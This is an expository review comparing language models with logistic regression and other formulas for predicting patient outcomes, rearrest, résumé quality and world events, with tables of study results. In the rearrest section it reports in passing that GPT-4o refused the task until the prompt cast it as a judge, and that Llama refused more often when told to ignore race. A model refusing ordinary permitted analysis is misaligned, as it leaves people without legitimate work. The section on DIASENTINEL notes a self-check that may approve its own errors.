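Recalibrating a model changes its probabilities but not its ranking, so whether a language model beats a simple statistical model depends mostly on which ranks people better. When a hospital has records of many past patients, models fitted to those records have usually predicted better than language models. Language models have done better when there were only 10 or 20 past patients to learn from, and they now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. Three language models from 2024 predicted rearrest no better than online workers or a commercial risk score.

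### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl's rule was that both sides should get the same facts, which is hard to ensure when one side reads prose. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, tested ways of detecting heart disease from 11 facts about each of 1,190 patients. A logistic regression was right about 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for GPT and Gemini models that saw no solved examples. But these models read short clinical reports that a language model had written from each patient's facts, and the reports contained mistakes. One sample report described a woman with chest pain type 4 as having typical angina, although type 4 means no symptoms in this dataset. After a round of corrections, about 5% of the values in the reports still did not match the original records.

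The language models also judged only 30 patients. With so few, an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points in either direction, so the top of that range is almost as high as the regression's accuracy.

Language models and statistical models should also both be tested on people whose outcomes they have not seen. Researchers can do this with a formula by fitting it on one group and testing it on another. It is harder with a language model because its training text may include the public dataset used for the test, a problem called leakage. If a model can predict rearrest correctly for 65% of defendants and has also memorized the outcomes of one defendant in ten, it will score 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 65% = 68.5% in the test, but only 65% on new defendants.

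The surest protection against leaked answers is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as the research group Epoch AI notes about one forecasting benchmark. Questions about past events are riskier even if the model's training ended before they happened, because a model that searches the web may find a page written afterwards. Such leaks are one reason *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting results, gives little weight to claims that models beat top forecasters on questions whose answers were already known.

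To avoid testing a model on patient data it may remember, researchers can use private records or records published after its training data ends. They can also test whether the model remembers the data. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had GPT-4o mini predict which of two scientific papers would get more citations. They then asked it to suggest a journal for each paper that had appeared in *Science*. It never suggested *Science* without a list to choose from, and chose it only 12% of the time from a list of four journals, so it probably did not remember the papers.

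Leakage can only help the language model. It therefore casts doubt on a win over a formula but not on a loss.

### Why logistic regression is hard to beat

On tables of medical data, methods that can learn curves and combinations often don't easily beat logistic regression, which only adds up weighted facts. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis of 145 carefully run comparisons, in which machine learning had no advantage in AUC.

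They give several reasons. Medical tables usually have few cues, which doctors already know to be relevant, and most of these raise or lower the risk fairly steadily. The outcome is often just yes or no. The data also contain many errors and gaps, which a flexible method can fit as if they were real patterns unless it has data on many patients. In one study, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, needed more than 20 times as many events (such as deaths) per cue as a regression. If 100 deaths are enough to fit the regression, the forest could need over 2,000.

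The 2019 analysis compared only AUC, because 56 of its 71 studies did not report calibration. Regression can also be unreliable when fitted to too few patients, because two samples from the same hospital can produce formulas that give the same person very different risks. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which 73% of the regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

Courts already use simple formulas of this kind. The PSA, a score that US judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, uses nine factors. According to *Man and machine* (2026), its points appear to be odds ratios from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of the outcome, so a factor with an odds ratio of 1.8 would get 2 points.

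Many of the medical comparisons use a stronger baseline than logistic regression, such as gradient-boosted trees, which Kuo and colleagues used. A language model that loses to boosted trees might still beat logistic regression, but evidence from Hu and colleagues suggests that the difference between the two baselines is usually small.

### Hospital patients

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees on two tasks. One was to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict which emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, would move to intensive care within 24 hours. Each language model judged 1,500 patients per task, and the trees were tested on patients left out of the fitting.

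| Method | AUC, going home | Brier score, going home | AUC, intensive care | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five solved examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-4's Brier score for predicting whether patients would go home was no better than 0.25, the score from giving every patient a 50% chance. GPT-3.5's AUC for intensive care shows that it could barely distinguish patients who needed it from those who didn't. Its Brier score for intensive care seems good, but probably few patients needed it, so low estimates for everyone would still score well.

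The design favored the trees in two ways. The Vanderbilt data included 15 facts from audit logs, which record what staff do in the hospital's computer system. Brown and colleagues chose those 15 because they were the most useful to boosted trees, and general medical knowledge is little help in interpreting such logs. The researchers also replaced missing numbers with −1, which trees can learn to treat as a separate case, while a language model may treat it as a real measurement. But the gaps in AUC are over 0.2, and these choices seem unlikely to explain all of that.

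GPT-4 is also several generations old, but in a test reported in *TRIAGE*, the newer GPT-5.1 still ranked patients worse than GRU-D, a neural network built for medical measurements taken at irregular times. GPT-5.1's area under the precision-recall curve was 7 points lower on one set of patients and 47 points lower on another. This measure drops sharply when a model gives high risks to many patients who turn out fine.

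Language models can predict much better when they reason before answering. *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 predicted which patients would develop epilepsy after a head injury with an AUC of 0.589 without reasoning and 0.808 with it. A study that tests a model only without reasoning may therefore badly underestimate it. Classifiers trained on the same patients' records still did better than GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and their results varied less.

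### Cancer survival

Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long patients with one of five types of cancer would live. One group of patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and the other from the Providence hospital network, whose private records could not have been in the training text. The researchers gave the language model a short description of each patient based on the recorded facts. As a baseline, they fitted a separate random survival forest, which averages many decision trees that predict survival time, to the same facts for each cancer type in each group.

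The two measures were the average error in years and the c-index, which is similar to the AUC. The c-index is the share of patient pairs in which the model predicts longer survival for the patient who lived longer.

A judge can have a low average error but a poor c-index, or the reverse. Suppose three patients live 1, 2 and 10 years. A doctor who predicts 2, 1 and 10 years has an average error of 0.7 years but puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, for a c-index of 0.67. A doctor who predicts 3, 5 and 13 years has an average error of 2.7 years but puts every pair in the right order, for a c-index of 1.

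GPT-5.6-Sol's errors in years were often close to the forest's.

| Patients | Language model's average error | Forest's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years |
| Non-small cell lung cancer, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years |
| Pancreatic cancer, Providence | 2.93 years | 2.77 years |
| Colorectal cancer, Providence | 7.71 years | 6.54 years |

The forest had the higher c-index for every cancer type in both groups. Even for the prostate patients in the table, where the language model had the smaller error, the language model's c-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82. So the language model estimates reasonably well how long people with a given cancer live, but it is worse than the forest at ranking them by survival. Ranking matters more to a clinic choosing patients for a trial than to a patient asking how long she has.

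The errors in years are also uncertain, because many patients were still alive when the records ended and the researchers had to estimate their survival. For breast cancer at Providence, where the language model also had the smaller error, more than half of the patients were alive after 20 years. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that the reported error for this group is close to a lower limit on the true error.

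The language model underestimated survival more over longer periods for nearly all cancer types. This may be because much of the writing on cancer survival describes patients who received older treatments. The paper is inconsistent about calibration. According to its results section, the model's survival curves fail the calibration test for every cancer type in both groups, but according to its discussion, the curves for two cancers at Providence pass.

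Across three runs of the test, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by 0.23 years, far less than the average error.

### When there are few past patients

A regression learns only from the cases it is given, while a language model has also been trained on medical textbooks. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) tested whether this extra training helps when data are scarce. They used three datasets published after the models' stated training cutoffs. One records which of 1,205 sepsis patients died within 30 days, and the others cover the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes and the type of acute leukemia.

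GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received 10, 20 or 50 solved cases in the prompt and then judged 400 other patients. The baselines were logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks designed for small tables, all trained on the same cases.

With 10 cases, the language models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94, and both did significantly better than every baseline on all three datasets. With 20 cases, their AUCs were still significantly higher on sepsis and stomach cancer. The baselines needed about 50 cases to do as well as the language models did with 10. The baselines' results also depended much more on which patients were in the training set.

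Bigan and Dufour then removed the medical context. They replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes such as C1, rescaled the numbers and called the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models lost their advantage, so the advantage must have come from what they already knew about the diseases and tests.

The language models did beat the statistical models, but the statistical models had too little data. Ten sepsis patients include only one or two deaths, which is too few for any method to learn the weights of 20 cues. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue would require 300 to 400 patients. A doctor with so little data would not fit a regression, but could use a formula that needs no training data, such as one point each for old age, low blood pressure and other known warning signs. Dawes found that equal weights work well if the direction of each cue's effect is right, and knowing those directions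 is part of the same general knowledge that helped the language models. Bigan and Dufour did not test such a formula, so their study shows that prior knowledge beats a tiny dataset, but not that a language model is needed to supply it.

The study has other limits. The raw token probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and needed correction. Two of the three tasks were to identify a patient's present condition rather than predict a later event. Both researchers work for a company, TinyPred.

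Zambrano Chaves and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 ranked people's ten-year risk of heart disease about as well as established clinical scores did, although other researchers found its probabilities poorly calibrated.

### Rearrest

The best-known test data on rearrest come from Broward County, Florida, where 7,214 defendants received scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid online workers to predict whether each of 1,000 of these defendants would commit another crime within two years. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and their majority vote was as accurate as COMPAS.

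Mallari and colleagues gave the same 1,000 cases to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. None did better than the workers or COMPAS. The best came close to COMPAS, but only when the prompt included the defendant's race. The average gap between the language models and COMPAS was under two percentage points. Mallari and colleagues find this impressive because nobody trained the models for the task. However, the data have been public since 2016, so the models may have seen the answers.

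All three language models predicted rearrest too often. The actual rearrest rate was 47.6%, and the workers and COMPAS predicted rearrest at about that rate. The language models exceeded it for every racial group, most of all for Hispanic defendants. A court that relied on the language models would detain more people than one that relied on COMPAS, with no gain in accuracy.

The models' answers matched the workers' majority vote for 83% to 87% of defendants, but matched COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. Suppose a model and the workers are each right about 65% of defendants and agree on 85%. Exactly one of them is right in the 15% where they differ, so both are wrong about 27.5%, compared with about 12% if their errors were unrelated. If an equally accurate tool agreed with the model on only 65% of defendants, both would be wrong about 17.5%. COMPAS can therefore correct more of a language model's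 errors than the workers can, and adding its prediction to the prompt did raise the models' accuracy more than adding the workers' vote.

When the prompt included an image, the two models that could process images predicted fewer rearrests and were generally more accurate, whether the image showed a person of the defendant's race and sex, showed a random person or was a blank placeholder. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image alone changes how the models decide. But in the prompts with images they also told the model that it was a judge, because GPT-4o otherwise refused to answer, and this instruction could have caused some or all of the change.

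Telling the models to ignore race and other protected characteristics also made Llama predict far fewer rearrests, reduced its accuracy, and made refusals more common.

A logistic regression with only two cues, age and number of prior crimes, does about as well as any of these methods. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) fitted it on the other 6,214 Florida defendants and tested it on the 1,000, where its AUC was 0.72. That corresponds to about 66% accuracy if the scores of those who were rearrested and those who were not follow bell curves of equal width. The recorded facts seem to contain limited information about rearrest, and combining them in a more complex way improves accuracy little.

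Lowe and colleagues tested whether a language model's judgments help predict rearrest beyond what the recorded facts already show. They used data on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. When GPT-4o mini judged these defendants one at a time, it predicted that none would reoffend, the opposite of the error on the Florida cases. The researchers therefore showed it pairs of defendants and asked which was more likely to reoffend. Each defendant's score was the number of times the model picked them.

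A random forest first sorted the defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, and the language model compared only people within the same group. This made the test strict, because the language model had to find differences that the forest had missed. Its score explained nothing more when added to a logistic regression that already contained the recorded facts and the forest's prediction.

GPT-4o mini's one-sentence explanations mostly cited past arrests and convictions, but criminal history did not predict rearrest in this group. Age was the best predictor, though a weak one. The model's scores rose slightly with age (a correlation of 0.28), perhaps because older people have had more time to accumulate convictions. Criminal history predicts rearrest in many places, and the model applied that rule to a group where it did not hold. A formula fitted to local data would avoid this mistake. GPT-4o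 mini is small and fairly old, so a stronger model might have found more signal, though it would have had the same weakly predictive facts.

### Choosing between résumés

To test a hiring tool properly, an employer would have to know how well each applicant would have done the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for this by using pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by construction. The researchers had language models write résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job advertisements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones. Nine models had to pick the better candidate or say that neither was better.

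The next table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the better candidate when Claude had written the résumés. Most scores were slightly higher when Gemini had written them.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Share of misses where the model chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 94% | 98% | 94% |
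| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 74% | 73% | 35% |

GPT-4o mini picked the stronger candidate in 50% of the closest pairs and the weaker one in only about 4%, favoring neither in the rest. This is much better than guessing, which would pick the weaker candidate half the time. Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in about 23% of these pairs. The results would therefore be different if an employer forced a model to choose.

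The models did worse on real résumés from Reddit. GPT-5's average fell from 94% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, several picked White men least often, while GPT-5 showed almost no preference.

The study's only statistical baseline is random choice. Keyword matching is the obvious simple alternative, but in Chen and Xiao's test two small language models picked the stronger candidate more often than it did. A checklist would be a better baseline. The stronger candidate in each pair has every relevant qualification of the weaker one and at least one more, so anyone who counts qualifications correctly will always choose the stronger candidate. The test therefore measures how reliably a model finds qualifications in a résumé, but not how well it weighs them.

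Real applicants usually have different strengths, and whether to prefer experience over a degree depends on which better predicts job performance. Apparently no published study has tested language models' résumé judgments against later job performance. Castleman and colleagues say that earlier studies compared models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, which may themselves be wrong. The formulas that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed had an average correlation of 0.44 with job performance, which a language model would have to exceed to improve on them.

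### Tables of facts and free text

Most of these comparisons gave the language model facts that a regression could use just as easily. The table shows which ones did, and includes Kuo and colleagues' test on patients with bleeding in the brain for comparison.

| Study | Task | Language model and year of study | Baseline | Source of the facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Going home within a day | GPT-4, 2025 | Boosted trees | Table | AUC 0.63 against 0.85 |
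| Brown and colleagues | Transfer to intensive care | GPT-4, 2025 | Boosted trees | Table | AUC 0.60 against 0.89 |
| Kuo and colleagues | Death from brain bleeding | GPT-5.3 Instant, 2026 | Boosted trees | Table | AUC 0.86 to 0.87 against 0.91 |
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues | Survival with prostate cancer | GPT-5.6-Sol, 2026 | Random survival forest | Table | c-index 0.75 against 0.82 |
| Bigan and Dufour | Three diseases, ten past patients | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 2026 | Five trained models | Table | Language models ahead |
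| Mallari and colleagues | Rearrest within two years | Three models, 2024 | COMPAS and online workers | Table | Language models no better |
| Lowe and colleagues | Rearrest within four years | GPT-4o mini, 2026 | Regression on recorded facts | Table | Nothing added |
| Lowe and colleagues | Citations of scientific papers | GPT-4o mini, 2026 | Forest on four recorded facts | Free text | Predictions improved |
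| Castleman and colleagues | Better of two résumés | GPT-5, 2026 | Random choice | Free text | 83% against 50% on the closest pairs |

When the facts come from a table, a language model's only advantage is information from outside the table, which matters less as the number of past cases grows. Lowe and colleagues found the same in a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students. GPT-4o mini's guesses about which of two students would score higher added some information to the recorded facts, which included an earlier test score, but they improved precision only as much as having 3% more students would.

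A language model can use information in free text that a regression doesn't receive. In the citation study, the recorded facts were the number of authors, the length, whether the paper was a review and whether its authors had posted it online themselves. The language model also read the titles and abstracts. For papers in *Science*, using its judgments improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. The baseline was weak because it had only those four facts, so the result shows that the text contains useful information but doesn't show that a language model is the best way to extract it.

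The same may be true of prisoners. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) describes a low-security facility whose records contained few useful facts about the people held there. Measures that a language model took from their exchanges with one another strongly predicted whether they would reoffend. The most widely used court data have no such text, which may be one reason the language models did not stand out on them.

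Language models that can read the text aren't always more accurate than statistical models either. GPT-5.2 read the clinical records of the patients with head injuries, but classifiers trained on those records predicted epilepsy better.

### Forecasting world events

Language models have their best record in predicting news events. On these questions they are usually compared with people, because events such as an election or a ceasefire have few close precedents for fitting a statistical model.

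ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model in an earlier round, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute then expected models to catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

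ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Some are generated from databases of, for example, stock prices. Models have an advantage on these because they can look up a lot of data and work out how often something happens. A simple formula fitted to the same data might also do well, and would be the closest equivalent to a hospital's risk score. The other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on these.

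The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems involves some extrapolation. The market questions have another weakness. Forecasters see the market price, so anyone who copies it gets the market's score, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. They may have done about equally well because both stayed near the price.

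The forecasting site Metaculus runs another contest, in which AI forecasting programs compete against a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the ten best programs' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
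| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. Adding weaker programs made the team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

These results don't carry over directly to predictions about patients or defendants. The programs can search for recent news and combine several models, and each question is about a different event. A hospital asks the same question about thousands of patients, usually with a fixed set of facts about each one, and that repetition lets a formula learn the right weights.

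## Letting the model read the case and a formula combine the facts

When a hospital or court knows the outcomes of many past cases, a formula usually combines the facts better than a language model does. But only the language model can read a doctor's note. One remedy is to have the language model extract the facts from the file and a formula combine them into a probability. The other remedies keep the language model as the judge, and each corrects one kind of error.

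| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average several runs of one model | Variation from run to run | Wrong weights and general severity | More runs |
| Average different judges | Part of what only one judge gets wrong | Errors the judges share | Several models or people |
| Model codes the cues, regression weighs them | Uneven and wrong weights | Misread cues and facts missing from the list | Outcomes of past cases |
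| Train the model on outcomes | Wrong weights and some miscalibration | Differences between the training hospital and others | Outcomes of many past cases |
| Recalibrate locally | Probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme | Poor ranking | Outcomes of several hundred local cases |

A hospital could have a model code each note three times, put the majority answers into a regression, and later correct the regression's probabilities using its own patients' outcomes.

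### Averaging runs and judges

Suppose a model's estimates for a typical defendant scatter by 6 points from run to run, around an average that is 8 points from his true risk. By the error equation, a single run is typically off by 10 points (√(6² + 8²)). Averaging ten runs cuts the random part to 1.9 points and the typical error to 8.2, and averaging a thousand would still leave an error of about 8.

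The error that remains after averaging can be large. *TRIAGE* tested two open models on 3,228 intensive care patients, and each model reasoned about every patient ten times. The researchers used the share of responses that predicted death as the patient's risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) of these averaged predictions was still 0.236 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.583 for Qwen3-14B. One cause was that the models tended to cite evidence for only one outcome. Telling them to weigh the evidence for both survival and death reduced the ECE only to 0.205 and 0.575.

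Averaging also helps little when a model gives nearly everyone the same grade. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) audited 4,600 ratings from nine models that graded answers to job interview questions from 1 to 5. The ratings were as varied as if the models had used two of the five grades equally often and no others. Averaging repeated ratings can separate an applicant who gets a 4 in 70% of runs and a 3 otherwise from one who gets a 4 in only 40%, because their averages are 3.7 and 3.4. Two applicants who get a 4 every time stay tied.

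Different kinds of judges may share fewer errors than repeated runs of the same model. Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) had language models score employment interviews and compared the scores with human raters' scores. Akhtar, who runs a company that sells hiring assessments, reports in *Can AI Replace Human Judgment in Hiring?* that one human rating combined with one model rating predicted the study's outside measure about as well as three human ratings did.

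The formula for averaging correlated errors shows how two ratings can be as accurate as three. Suppose each judge is typically off by 10 points and two people's errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because interviewers fall for the same kind of charm. Averaging three people's ratings then gives a typical error of 8.2 points. Averaging one person's rating with that of an equally accurate model gives the same error if their errors correlate at 0.33. So the model doesn't have to be more accurate than a person, as long as its mistakes are different enough. This may not hold in other settings, such as the Florida rearrest cases, where the models and the online workers agreed so often that they would correct few of each other's errors.

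Akhtar also reports that when the models in the interview study cut only the lowest-scoring quarter of candidates, they kept everyone the human raters would have selected. When a model alone chose a small number of finalists, it picked 41% to 62% of the people the humans chose. These figures measure agreement with human raters, so they don't show whether the models or the humans chose better workers.

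The models' scores also differed between groups of applicants, often by more than the human scores did. Averaging repeated runs does not reduce this gap. If a model puts one group 4 points further behind another than human raters do, averaging its score with one human score cuts the extra gap to 2 points.

### From a note to a cue to a score

Akhtar classifies AI hiring tools as a sophisticated form of mechanical prediction. This is true of a tool that puts test scores through a fixed formula, but a language model that reads an interview and gives an overall rating is a holistic judge. To make the process mechanical, an employer has to use a fixed formula, rather than the language model, to produce the overall rating.

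Suppose a court officer interviews the 24-year-old man with three prior convictions and writes:

"Has stayed with friends since losing his apartment in July. Laid off from the warehouse last month, starts with a roofing crew on Monday. Sister came with him."

The court gives a language model this note and two questions. Does he have a fixed address, and does he have a job today? For each, the model answers yes or no and copies out the sentence that supports its answer. A statistician has already had the same model answer the same questions about several thousand past defendants and fitted a regression to their rearrests. The result, with invented weights, is

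z = 0.3 − 0.05 × age + 0.2 × prior convictions + 0.3 if the charge is a felony + 0.6 if no fixed address − 0.5 if employed

The man has no fixed address and no job today, so z is 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.6, which gives 65%. The formula without the note gave 55%.

If the model counts the roofing job, z falls to 0.1 and the probability to 52%. For a 44-year-old man with the same record and note, the probability is 29% if the model counts the job and 40% if it doesn't, so a court with a 40% cutoff would detain him only in the second case. The question therefore needs an exact definition, such as "has a job on the day of the interview".

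Misreadings still matter, but they are easier to catch and their effects are easier to limit. A clerk can compare the answer with the copied sentence. A wrong answer about employment always shifts z by 0.5, whereas a reworded note can move a model's overall estimate by any amount. The statistician has to fit the regression to the language model's own answers rather than to a person's, so that if the model often misreads employment, the regression will give that cue less weight. Because the weights depend on the model's errors, a court that switches to a new model should have it recode some of the old notes before relying on the old weights.

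There is evidence that this kind of text can predict outcomes. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* covers 982 women and 1,649 men who stayed an average of about 120 days in low-security facilities in a Midwestern state. As part of their therapy, residents wrote one another about 206,000 short notes of praise or correction. The researchers used BERT, an early language model that reads text but doesn't write it, to turn each note into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Notes with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

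They then predicted who would return to prison within three years, which 22% of the women and 25% of the men did. On people left out of the fitting, the AUC was slightly above 0.5 with only the facts recorded before entry and between 0.70 and 0.72 with the notes.

Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 past cases per cue would require at least 11,500 people for a regression on 768 numbers. The researchers instead used the lasso, a regression that penalizes every weight and so sets many to zero, and also tried training BERT itself on the outcomes.

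The gain looks large partly because the starting point was low. In Florida, age and prior crimes alone reach an AUC of 0.72. The notes build up during a resident's stay, so they could help staff decide whom to support before release, but they couldn't help a judge at the first hearing.

An embedding also differs from the cues in the roofing example because nobody can look at one of its 768 numbers and tell whether the model misread the note. The researchers had another language model sort the notes into four named types, such as rule violations and community support, but they used these types to study how residents influence each other. The improvement in prediction came from the embeddings, so it is uncertain how much of it would remain if readable cues were used instead.

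Models can code cues from text fairly well. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, the average correlation between computer scores for applicants' personal qualities and research assistants' ratings was 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men. Of the correlations for separate groups of applicants, 13% differed significantly between groups, and in about half of those the scores were more accurate for the marginalized group.

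### Training the model on outcomes

A hospital can also train the language model on its patients' outcomes instead of handing the cues to a regression, so that the model learns to weigh the cues better while still reading the case and combining the facts itself. In *TRIAGE*, zero-shot GPT-5.1 ranked patients far worse than the specialized network GRU-D. The paper also shows how much such training improves a far smaller model.

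The researchers first looked at why reasoning made the risk scores so crude. They took each risk score from the probabilities of the answer tokens. When gpt-oss-120b answered at once, the probability of its preferred answer ranged from 0.5 to 1. When it reasoned first, that probability was at least 0.9998 for every patient, which leaves almost nothing to rank patients by. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended in a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and the answer token repeated it.

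To address this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately and then give its answer, with no verdict in between. First the model imitated examples in which a stronger model had written both sets of reasons and the researchers had added the true outcome. Then it learned by reinforcement, producing its own answers and receiving higher rewards when patients who died got clearly higher scores than patients who survived.

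The table shows results for one dataset of hospital deaths, with the precision-recall measure out of 100.

| Method | AUC | Precision-recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | 0.697 | 26.7 |
| Trained on outcomes, one-sided reasons, average of 10 runs | 0.838 | 43.1 |
| Trained on outcomes, no reasons | 0.864 | 53.4 |
| Trained on outcomes, reasons for both sides | 0.869 | 56.4 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 0.873 | 59.0 |
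| GRU-D | 0.871 | 56.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the outcomes. Writing reasons for both sides raised the precision-recall measure by a few points. Writing reasons for only one side made the results worse, and ten runs did not make up the loss.

The reinforcement stage mattered more for calibration. It cut the average ECE over five datasets from 0.180 to 0.038. Part of the initial error may have come from the first stage, which used extra examples of patients with the rarer outcome, because a model trained that way tends to overestimate the risk of that outcome. Platt scaling can correct this kind of error with much less computation.

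Averaged over the five datasets, the trained model did slightly better than specialized networks, with a precision-recall score of 57.4 compared with 55.5 for GRU-D. Many of the gaps between it and the best network on a given dataset were smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. Its main advantage is that a doctor can read its reasons, which seem to be connected to its predictions. Deleting the measurements cited in the reasons changed the predictions much more than deleting the same number at random.

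### How many local patients a correction needs

A formula or a trained model can still give the wrong probabilities in a new hospital where the outcome is more or less common. The standard fix is to refit the probabilities on local patients. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, from October 2026, gives a rough idea of how many patients this requires. It tested logistic regression and three tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables so that they can predict from a new table without fitting. Most of the tests used simulated patients, whose true risks are known exactly.

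On real patients, no method stayed calibrated when the outcome became more or less common, but recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected the error. Recalibration on only 100 could increase the error. In one simulation where 10% of patients had the outcome, it raised the average gap between predicted and true risk from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points for TabPFN-3.5, one of the networks.

Sampling error explains this. If the true rate of an outcome is 10%, the observed rate is typically off by 3 points in a sample of 100 patients and by 1.3 points in a sample of 500. Recalibration carries this error into the predictions, so it makes them worse when the model's original error was smaller. For most of the models developed on 3,000 patients, even recalibration on 500 added 0.4 to 1.1 points to the average gap.

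Language models often have much larger errors before recalibration, which is why even 50 local patients greatly improved the probabilities of Lee and colleagues' hospital model. So a hospital should first measure how far off its model is. The simulation tried such a rule, which recalibrates a model only if a statistical test finds its probabilities wrong, and flags the model if another test still finds a problem afterwards. Between 86% and 88% of the flagged models were still poorly calibrated. The lack of a flag was weaker evidence that a model was well calibrated.

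Five hundred patients are enough to correct an existing model, but fitting one from scratch takes more. Even with 3,000 patients, the regression and two of the three networks gave risks close to the truth in only 63% to 83% of samples when the outcome rate was 10% or 30%. When the rate was 3%, only 35% to 50% of samples did.

### Agents around a risk score

A hospital can also use language-model agents with a separate risk score. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a hospital in Taiwan. The system estimates patients' risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report on any patient the doctor selects.

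The score comes from a version of the language model Qwen2.5-14B that the researchers trained on past patients. Its raw estimates averaged 21.3% on held-out patients, of whom only 6.0% developed diabetes. Platt scaling fixed this almost entirely by lowering everyone's log-odds by 1.57, which divides the odds by about 4.8. After scaling, the average predicted risk in the high-risk group was 11.5%, and 11.7% of the group developed diabetes.

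In this system, fixed rules do much of the reading and a language model makes the prediction, which reverses the usual division of labor. Six threshold rules flag warning signs, such as a blood sugar reading in the prediabetic range, and other rules label each measurement as rising, stable or improving. The language model then writes the report, using passages it receives from diabetes guidelines.

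Before the doctor sees the report, four rule-based checks compare its risk score, laboratory values, trends and citations with the underlying records. In a fifth check, a language model judges whether the guidelines support each recommendation. The checks can flag a problem but can't change the report, and the doctor can accept or override what they find. In a demonstration, the researchers altered a report to claim that a patient's fasting glucose was rising, and the trend check flagged the claim and showed that the trend was recorded as "stable". The fifth check is weaker because the same Qwen model writes the report and may accept its own mistakes.

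The language model isn't clearly better than simpler methods at prediction. On 2,491 test patients, its AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.731 for boosted trees (XGBoost) and 0.697 for logistic regression, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On the precision-recall measure, XGBoost scored 21 points and the language model scored 15. The score is a separate component that the rest of the system stores and reuses, so the hospital could replace the language model with XGBoost and keep everything else.

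### Whether agents defer to a formula

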